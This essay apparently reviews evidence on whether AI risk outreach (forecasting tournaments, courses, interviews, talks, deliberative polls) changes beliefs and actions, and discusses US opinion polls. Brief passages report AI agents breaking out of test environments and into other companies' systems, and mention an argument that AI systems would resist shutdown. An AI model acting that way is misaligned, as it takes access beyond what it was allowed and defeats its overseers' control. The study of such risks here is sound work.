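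A positive finding would still raise the sceptics' median estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which fits their complaint that the case for concern was theoretical and had not been demonstrated. AI agents have since broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

The question each camp found most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. The sceptics would look to other superforecasters, while the concerned group would look at whether at least three of five AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Richard Ngo, had halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about the researchers said that such a change would make no difference to them. Inviting a famous safety researcher may therefore do little to win over doubters, since the speaker's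 authority may count only with people who already agree.

The participants were also not very good at predicting what would change their minds. Many in the concerned group did not expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet political attention was the main reason they gave when their estimates did change. Their median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes on a scenario in which AI killed growing numbers of people in two incidents. The median fell to 17% when they spent an hour on it, presumably because some thought such incidents would provoke a serious response.

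### Why the camps still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. One was that the participants had not engaged enough or had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because people put in many hours and, in a final survey, each camp could list the other's main arguments. Both camps knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This was a large omission, because the sceptics' main argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

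Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. No single question about events before 2030 accounted for more than about 5 to 10% of it. Several surprises together might account for more, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

There was much better evidence that the camps disagreed about the longer term, though even there they had more in common than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. They also gave fairly similar odds that AI would at some point in the next thousand years cause extinction, halve the population or make average well-being very low, and disagreed mainly about when this would happen.

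| Period | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. I would not put too much weight on the agreement about the next thousand years, since nobody has a record of forecasting on that scale. But the agreement does show that many of the sceptics had more doubts about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would.

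The last explanation was that the two camps see the world differently. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long chains of reasoning, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something smarter. This explanation seems plausible, though it is the researchers' interpretation of the discussions and they didn't test it. Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory because there is no past example to point to.

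### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the 2022 forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On the four questions about AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were furthest off on AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

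In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment of 2021 to 2023, AI researchers and superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI tests, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of any long-term risk. Being right about a mathematics contest therefore does not show that the concerned camp was right about extinction. Still, the sceptics' low estimates for this century relied partly on AI developing slowly, and that part of their case now looks weaker, though their argument that it is very hard to kill everyone is unaffected.

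### When everyone in the room agrees

FRI worked hard to mix people who disagreed, which most reading groups on AI risk do not do. When people who lean one way discuss a subject among themselves, they tend to lean further that way afterwards, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

In a 2005 experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people in Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. The participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss questions such as whether the US should sign a treaty on global warming. On a ten-point scale, average support for the treaty rose from about 9.2 to 9.4 in Boulder and fell from about 5.1 to 3.0 in Colorado Springs. The difference between the cities grew from about 4 points to 6.5. People gave their answers anonymously, so they were not just saying what their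 group wanted to hear.

In a like-minded group, people mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and most people also like to fit in. The Colorado Springs groups moved furthest on the treaty, where they had started near the middle of the scale. A newcomer to AI risk with no firm view may be in a similar position.

An introductory course on AI safety has many of the same features. People apply because the subject already interests or worries them, the readings mostly argue for concern, and the facilitator is often concerned too. If the group's average estimate of the danger doubles in six weeks, the members may have learned something true or may have talked each other into it, and a before-and-after survey couldn't distinguish the two. A club of people who think AI risk is nonsense would have the same problem.

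*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the views people support during a discussion strongly predict where the group's opinion goes, especially when they justify those views well. But a one-sided group can give excellent reasons for its view without ever hearing the opposing case.

### Deliberation among ordinary citizens

Deliberative polls are designed to avoid this. Organisers recruit a sample of the public with differing views, give everyone balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small groups and question experts. Participants answer the same survey before and after.

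*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes discussions about AI agents among 503 people in the US and India in November 2025. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. During the discussions, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. This result is more useful than a rise or fall in general worry because it shows what people want done.

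After an earlier forum with Meta, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found statistically significant and substantial changes on some questions. Research on these polls has found that they can make people more optimistic about AI, whereas talks and essays on AI risk mostly make people more worried. Balanced materials may partly explain the difference, but so may the subject, since people who spend a day discussing how chatbots should behave are not thinking about extinction. Companies that sell AI helped to organise both forums. Balanced materials cannot make up for a narrow question, and a company is much more comfortable with people discussing how an agent should ask permission than whether to build it.

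*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports a US poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025. Unlike most studies of AI risk events, the poll had a control group. It compared 202 participants from across the country with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. The participants discussed algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. An organiser could use the same design for extinction risk, but would need to measure how far apart opinions are as well as the average, because the average can shift a long way while the people at either end stay just as far apart.

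Citizens' assemblies also ask people to agree on what to do. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI, which appear in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Trying to agree on policy may be a better use of a discussion group's time than arguing about probabilities. One of FRI's sceptics said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

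## Do participants act differently afterwards?

People can leave a talk more worried about AI and still do nothing, but far fewer studies look at what participants do afterwards than at what they think. Nearly all the studies of behaviour are about careers, because the organisers who keep in touch with participants are recruiters. Groups that want listeners to phone a politician do not seem to have published how many do.

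### Interviews with AI researchers

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) is the most careful follow-up of AI researchers. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. All but five had submitted papers to one of two major machine learning conferences. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the interviews were held on Zoom, lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and were paid. Gates presented two arguments, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have reasons to stop people switching them off, and then discussed each researcher's objections.

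Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About 42 of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

The second question could cover anything from reading a paper to changing a research programme. None of the people who reported a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Gates found this strange. It may mean that the actions were small, or that interest expressed at the end of a conversation poorly predicts what someone will do. During the interviews, Gates also asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything. The 24 who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

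Of the 55 researchers who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or an incentive. Gates concluded that researchers need to hear about concrete projects close to their current work, since few will leave their field because of a philosophical argument.

The follow-up ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the heavy news coverage after its release cannot explain the answers, though it might in later studies. But Gates had no comparison group, and the person who asked about lasting effects had also tried to produce them.

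The researchers were also unusual. Fewer than 5% of those invited from the conferences agreed to talk, by Gates's recollection, which tilted the sample towards friendly people who had time and wanted to help or wanted the money. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it did not specifically attract people who were already worried about it. If 5% of researchers accept and 15% of those act, 1,000 invitations lead to 50 interviews and seven or eight people who do something new. The 97 interviews took roughly 80 hours of conversation, or about seven hours for each person who acted, which is very little time if the actions were research projects but rather a lot if they were reading an article.

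### Students in British Columbia and Germany

At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh asked students in their introductory course how much they agreed with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The average was 3.41 among the 22 students who answered after the first session, and 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the seventh and last session. The median was 3.5 both times.

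Even this small rise may only reflect who left. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match them up. Suppose the last 16 people were among the first 22 and none of them changed their answer. The six who left would then have started with an average of:

(22 × 3.41 − 16 × 3.69) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7

That is a believable figure for people who stop coming to a course on AI safety, so the course may have changed nobody's intentions.

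The result surprised Josh, who had arrived believing that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade and could not see why the participants were not acting as if that were true. The founders' first explanation was that AI safety jobs, especially paid ones, are few and competitive. Unlike groups at Harvard and Berkeley, theirs had no former members in impressive jobs for students to copy. The university had no professors interested in the subject, and Western Canada had no significant AI safety organisation. Some students also needed a steady income or had families who expected one.

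The founders also say students may not have thought AI safety important enough to study it unpaid while applying for jobs. They think the arguments often take months or years to sink in, and that few people ever take an idea seriously enough to rearrange their lives around it.

These two kinds of explanation call for different remedies. The group's successors are planning projects, dinners with local people in the field, and a guide to the skills that training programmes look for. These plans make sense if jobs are the obstacle, since a better argument would not help. If belief is the obstacle, seven weeks may be too short.

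The group mostly failed to get students to do anything practical. It offered an optional project during a reading break, and nobody did one. It then held a one-day event for projects, and two people came. But the event had no mentors and was held the week before final exams, when even students who were completely convinced about AI risk would have had to revise.

About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group influenced at least some of them. Its programmes drew only about 50 people in the first year, so seven is more than one would expect from the survey. An average is a bad way to detect large changes in a few people. If two of the 16 students had raised their answers by two points each and nobody else's had changed, the average would have risen by 0.25, nearly all of the rise that disappointed the founders. For a recruiter who wants two new researchers,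 the number of participants who enter the field is a better measure.

AIS Collab Germany, a discussion programme that ran mostly online, reports that 118 people applied in winter 2023, 63 came at least once and 30 completed the course. In summer 2024, 60 people came at least once and 38 completed it. The organisers say that about a quarter of participants planned to pursue a career in AI safety, and that between 25% and 50% would not otherwise have engaged with the subject.

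These percentages come from very few people. About 18 of the 63 winter participants and about 8 of the 60 summer participants answered the survey, and six or seven people in all seem to have told the organisers that they planned such a career. The organisers say that the results are only indicative. They also asked only whether people would otherwise have engaged with AI safety content or programmes at all, not whether they would otherwise have planned a career in the field.

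The programme directly recorded one kind of behaviour, whether participants submitted an optional project. Fewer than five did so in winter and two in summer. Organising and moderating took nine or ten hours for each person who completed the course, which is little enough time that the programme may still have been worth running for a handful of people. Its organisers recommended making projects compulsory and contacting participants again after three months.

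### What BlueDot's 2022 course cost per added worker

BlueDot's staff looked up what participants did afterwards, which is better than relying on a questionnaire alone. Their 2022 AI alignment course, run while they were still at EA Cambridge, received 450 applications and offered 342 places at a cost of £440 each. From the application forms, the staff judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for all 342 online and also sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full time, an increase of 105.

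BlueDot's staff did not credit the course with bringing all 105 people into AI safety. When they applied, 85 of the participants had already told BlueDot that they wanted to work in the field and had some idea how. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and the staff believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. However, the conclusion of the analysis counts all 20 as people who would not have.

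The course cost 342 × £440 = £150,480 in total. The cost per added worker depends on how many of them the course really added:

| Who counts as added by the course | Workers | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | About £1,400 |
| People with no earlier plans, as the organisers estimate | 20 | About £7,500 |
| One in ten of those who entered | 10 or 11 | About £14,300 |
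| A quarter of the organisers' estimate | 5 | About £30,100 |

The third row uses the assumption that 80,000 Hours made about BlueDot's alumni in general. The last row is a guess, but a reasonable one. Someone who spends weeks on a free course about AI alignment has shown some interest in it, whatever they wrote about their career plans. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, and many people who had no plans to work on AI that January had changed their minds by 2024 without taking any course.

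Even £30,000 is less than a year's salary for most researchers. If the field needs these people and they are good at the work, the course was good value in every row of the table. The main risk is that there are almost no such people, in which case the course was poor value however little it cost. The £440 also excludes participants' time and the cost of their later training. A fellowship that took on one of the 20 afterwards could count the same person as its own success.

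The 85 with earlier plans may also have benefited. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them. If each started three months earlier because of the course, it added about 21 years of work in total, or half of one long career. People who expect powerful AI within a few years would value those early months much more highly than this total suggests.

BlueDot's staff could also have looked up the 108 applicants they rejected in the same way. If a fifth of them had entered the field anyway, that would have been a useful warning that graduates might have done so without the course, though the rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average. The staff also had little idea who attended or did the reading in 2022, because facilitators mostly didn't report it, so some of the 123 "graduates" may have attended very few meetings.

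### An audit of 17 training programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist checked how 17 programmes measured their results, including BlueDot, MATS, ARENA, SPAR and several research fellowships. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no connection with any of the programmes. None had published a comparison group, even a follow-up of rejected applicants. None had announced before a round began which outcomes it would measure. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

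BlueDot stated that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support this. Programmes that published reports tended to give lower figures. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest of the 17 programmes, was the only one to pay for an outside assessment and publish all of it.

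MATS was among the more open programmes. In its alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are likely to enter the field anyway, so a programme that selects them can have excellent results that it did not cause.

A member of MATS's staff replied that the programme mainly aimed to help people progress faster, and that getting hired was not supposed to depend on it. By this account, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. For 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" can mean even a small chance. The reply also quoted the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as saying that the organisation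 would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one organisation could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

The same person said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in detail but had never published the results. Applicants and other donors cannot check private evaluations, and a funder has some reason to judge its own past grants favourably. Such evaluations can still be very good, and a funder that knows the field may understand it better than an outside statistician does. The person also said that rich programmes had not paid for outside assessments because they had not needed them to raise money.

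ML4Good, which runs short training camps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good promised to try a comparison group for its next round. Another reader thought that nobody should care much at this stage about measuring whether programmes work, because the reader believed they did.

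### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The audit recommended a method economists call regression discontinuity. A popular programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Scores are imprecise, so the last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably about equally good. If people just above the cutoff later enter AI safety much more often than people just below it, the programme is the most likely reason. The programme can do this with old records if it handles past applicants' data lawfully, and it can look up their jobs online 18 months after the decision.

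Some evidence suggests that scores in this field are imprecise. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the typical rating had changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had initially been rated "below average".

The main practical difficulty is numbers. Suppose 40% of people just above the line enter the field and 30% of people just below it do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need this many people on each side:

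7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

A programme with 20 applicants just above the admissions cutoff and 20 just below it would need about 18 rounds, and a full regression would need even more people. The audit therefore proposed that programmes combine their data.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good raised a more basic objection. The three best participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, they said, and the comparison leaves them out because no applicants like them are rejected. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true, since a brilliant applicant may be certain to enter the field and still found a better organisation because of someone they met on the programme. A funder can use the method to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not to decide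 whether the programme should exist.

Rejection can also affect what applicants do next. Thijs Bol and colleagues used the method on early-career research grants in the Netherlands and found that applicants who narrowly won went on to receive more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards. The comparison will make an AI safety course look more effective than it is if rejected applicants give up out of discouragement, and less effective if they take a rival course instead.

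The MATS employee was replying partly to a stronger proposal, to admit people by lottery among the best applicants. Mentors at MATS volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the employee thought that with only a few years left before very powerful AI, the rounds mattered too much to risk weakening any of them. These objections apply to a lottery but not to looking at old records, which would not change who was admitted.

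Comparing participants with rejected applicants suits selective programmes. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024, leaving one person for comparison, and public lectures have no rejected applicants. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether an employer could have hired someone just as good instead. The audit suggests asking hiring managers whom they would have chosen otherwise.

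### Lectures and group decisions in wartime

Nobody has run a controlled test of whether an AI risk event changes what people do, but psychologists have tested similar events about other topics, most famously offal.

During the Second World War, the US government wanted families to eat less of the meat it needed to ration. Officials classed meats such as beef and pork as restricted, and organ meats such as hearts, kidneys and sweetbreads as unrestricted (Wansink, 2002). For the National Research Council's Committee on Food Habits, the psychologist Kurt Lewin studied how to get housewives to serve the unrestricted meats.

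Lewin's team worked with six groups of 13 to 17 Red Cross volunteers, all women. Three groups heard an attractive lecture on nutrition and the war effort, and received recipes. In the other three, a leader got the women to discuss what stopped people like them from serving these meats, such as the smell or a husband's complaints. An expert then offered the same kind of advice as the lecturer. At the end, the leader asked for a show of hands from everyone willing to try one of the meats in the next week. At follow-up, 32% of the women in the discussion groups had served a meat they had never served before, compared with 3% of those who heard the lecture.

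That is a very large difference, though with groups of this size it comes to about 14 women against one or two. Discussion may not be the only cause, because the two sets of groups differed in several other ways. Different people led them, only the discussion groups raised their hands, and only they knew that somebody would check.

Edith Bennett tested some of these factors separately in research at the University of Michigan, published in 1955. She wanted students to volunteer for experiments. Some groups discussed volunteering, some heard a lecture, and some did neither. She asked some students to decide, openly or anonymously, whether they would volunteer, and did not ask the others to decide.

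Bennett found that discussion worked no better than a lecture, and that a public decision worked no better than a private one. Students were more likely to volunteer if they had been asked to decide whether to, and if they believed that most of their group had decided to do it. On this evidence, Lewin's lecturers may have failed mainly because they didn't ask their audience to make a decision. A lecturer on AI risk could easily ask for one.

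Bennett's results come from one experiment in which students decided about a small favour, so they are not conclusive. Still, they are a good reason for organisers to spend less time debating whether to use lectures or discussion groups and more time planning the last ten minutes of each session. AIS Collab Germany has suggested giving participants a template for a personal action plan. Bennett's findings suggest that participants should fill it in before they leave and hear what the others have decided.

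### Ethics classes and meat

The closest modern test took place in ordinary classes at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. Schwitzgebel, who ran it, had earlier reviewed the few existing studies in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) and found no overall effect of ethics teaching on behaviour, though the research was too limited to settle the question. His own studies had also found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. His two collaborators on the 2017 test, both philosophers, expected a different result. One was Peter Singer, probably the best-known philosophical critic of eating meat.

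In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four large classes into two groups. One group read a ten-page article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could choose to watch an 11-minute video. The other group did the same kind of work on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

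The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Singer had expected this difference, but Schwitzgebel had not. Across all purchases, including snacks, the share in the group that had studied meat fell from 28% to 25%, or by about one purchase in 30.

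Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. Most of the fall in meat consumption seems to have come from many students eating a little less, and it lasted at least several weeks. Students' opinions were also a poor guide to what they bought. The correlation between thinking meat unethical and buying it was only −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. How worried people say they are about AI may be an equally poor guide to who will act on that worry.

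The study had weaknesses. The university assigned students to groups almost at random for most of the spring classes, but not for the autumn ones. The teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were all vegetarians who had volunteered to teach them. The researchers had also given students $10 vouchers for one restaurant and found no effect there, with about 10% of each group buying a meal without meat. Only a third of the vouchers were used, so this is weak evidence against the main result.

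There was also a hint that teaching can backfire. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realised how much they would have to give up. Asking people for a very large sacrifice in an AI risk talk could have the same effect.

The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She also thought that another nudge might reverse the effect.

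*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study, run in 2019, that dealt with some of these doubts. All 730 students studied meat ethics, about half with the video and half without, and this time most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%. That share barely changed among 226 students who had not taken the classes. Meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

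The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, and they had not assigned the comparison students at random. The video made no detectable difference to opinions. Meat purchases fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, though the smaller fall was only just significant. Reading and calm discussion therefore probably had an effect without the upsetting footage, but the evidence is not strong.

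At the end of each class, the teaching assistant invited students to promise to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room while they decided. They signed with a drawing instead of a name. About 39% made the promise, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. In one class a student stood up and announced that they would do it, and others seemed to follow. This looks very much like Bennett's finding that people act when they think the group has decided to.

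Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil and others at Occidental College, where economics students heard about how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

The meat studies show that one ordinary class can change what people do. No one has shown this for an AI risk event. But the researchers chose meat partly because it gave them a good chance of finding an effect. Many students already half believed that they should eat less of it, and a student who is persuaded can do so at lunch the next day, at no extra cost, and try again the day after.

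Unlike choosing a vegetarian lunch, starting a career in AI safety can take years of preparation and depends on somebody else offering a job. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a 50-minute class would get people to do it, and Lucy and Josh's results suggest that seven two-hour meetings mostly don't. The meat studies found a small shift among many people, which would also be of little use to recruiters for AI safety jobs.

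Small political acts, such as emailing a representative, are the better comparison. They resemble serving kidneys for dinner or volunteering for an experiment, and the organiser can ask for them on the spot. Fading also matters less, because people can send an email on the night of the talk, before the talk's effect wears off.

An organiser who gives the same talk in 20 libraries could cheaply test whether more people write to their representative when the talk includes time to do it. In ten libraries, chosen at random, the talk would end with questions as usual. In the other ten, the speaker would stop ten minutes early, ask people to decide whether to write, and give them time to do it. Audiences at all 20 libraries would get a web link for sending a message, with a different code for each library, so the organiser could count the messages without asking people what they had done.

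The speaker should leave the room while people decide, as the teaching assistants did in Riverside, and should not ask for a show of hands, because people could be influenced more by those around them than by the argument.

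## Does a more aware public make AI safer?

A letter to a representative makes AI safer only if it leads someone with power over AI companies to act differently. Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on whether public awareness has this effect, because no two countries are identical. But Americans have become much more aware of the danger since 2022, and events in 2026 gave voters and governments many reasons to act.

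### A rise from 7% to 34%

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has been asking people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It considers people aware of AI risk if they list AI. The answers "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The question doesn't mention AI, so the people who list it thought of the danger unprompted.

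| Survey | Participants | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Up to 500, some of them Dutch | 7% |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% |
| Second half of 2026 | 300 | 34% |

The Observatory describes its method as a survey of 300 US adults. However, the first two figures match participants' initial answers in its experiments with news items, and the second experiment had 350 participants, according to *AI X-risk in the news*. The start of the trend is therefore less reliable than the end.

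To see whether the latest rise could be luck, treat the last two surveys as random samples of 300. The standard error of the difference, roughly the typical size of a chance gap between two such samples, is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037

The 10-point rise in awareness has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If awareness had not changed, a rise this large would turn up only about one time in 150. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The rise from 12% to 15% between 2023 and 2024 is small enough to be chance.

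The Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years. It rose by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about a point a month afterwards. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

A bigger problem is that the samples aren't random. A reader of *Paper Summary*, a post about the Observatory's first experiment, warned that people who take surveys on Prolific are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This matters more now than in 2022 because concern has grown mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. On those figures,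 concern would rise by 14 points in a sample with three liberals for every conservative, but by 9 points in an evenly divided one. The Observatory's results may therefore exaggerate the national trend.

Readers of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's post about the December 2025 survey, raised a different doubt, that someone may know the argument about AI and still think other catastrophes more likely. The post's author accepted this but doubted that it made much difference, because few other causes of extinction worry many people. That seems hasty. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 55% chose nuclear war and 38% climate change, but only about 17% chose AI. Someone who also worries about pandemics or asteroids could use all three choices on causes other than AI.

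### News reaches far more people than talks

The US has about 270 million adults, so a rise of 10 points would be about 27 million people. BlueDot Impact has trained about 12,000 people since its first reading groups, but they were in many countries and some of the training was on biosecurity. The AI Safety Awareness Project had reached about 1,000 library patrons by January 2026. Campus groups, lectures and book clubs might bring the total to 50,000 Americans, though that is probably generous. Even if all of them began naming AI because of what they heard, they would account for about one five-hundredth of the rise. To explain the rest, each would have had to convince more than 500 other people.

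The news has a much larger audience than talks and courses. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That would be about 186 million people. Some respondents surely said so to seem informed, but even a tenth of that number is hundreds of times the audience for talks and courses.

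There was a lot of AI news besides the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents. In September a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over the danger of extinction. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), warnings from current and former employees then prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to write in favour of slowing down.

These events cannot explain the whole trend, because awareness was already at 24% before they happened. ChatGPT came out days before the first survey, and AI products kept improving throughout. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out three months before the December 2025 survey, and its authors' interviews drew millions of views. The book is therefore the outreach effort most likely to have affected a national poll, although many viewers live outside the US and some watched more than one interview. The latest figure may fall back, since people name AI more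 readily just after a news item about it.

Awareness-raising may have influenced the news itself, though. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who helped test the first Cambridge curriculum in 2021, said in September that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. Training researchers, some of whom go on to work at AI companies, also produces people whom reporters will quote when something goes wrong. This effect is very hard to measure, but a course might easily raise public awareness more through one graduate who later resigns publicly than through everything the other graduates tell their friends.

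### Most people agree, but few put AI first

Large majorities of Americans say that AI is dangerous and that somebody should control it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults the same month, reported by The Blaze, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 48% wanted a pause.

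Support for rules was already high before the incidents. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The questions differ, but a year and a half of alarming news seems to have changed support by only a few points. General opinion of AI hardly changed either. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be sampling error.

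AI looks much less important in polls that also ask about other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Even 44% overstates its importance, because voters could call any number of issues very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight issues, and AI was below the average of 51% per issue.

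Congress has similar reasons to put off regulating AI. In an AP-NORC poll before the election, about 4 in 10 voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living and 7 in 10 for ending the war with Iran (Boston 25 News, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

The hardest test is an open-ended question, because people have to think of AI themselves. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. From January to July 2026, less than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology in every month except April, when 1% did. July's share amounts to fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. Gallup may have counted some people who fear losing their jobs to AI under unemployment instead, but that category was tiny too. The July interviews ended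 on the 19th, before companies had disclosed most of the summer's incidents, so the figure may have risen since.

A member of the Observatory's staff once hoped to see a tipping point between 10% and 25% awareness. By the Observatory's own measure, awareness has passed that range. But the best-known research on such thresholds is about committed minorities who keep pressing everyone else to change, and writing "AI" in a survey doesn't require that commitment.

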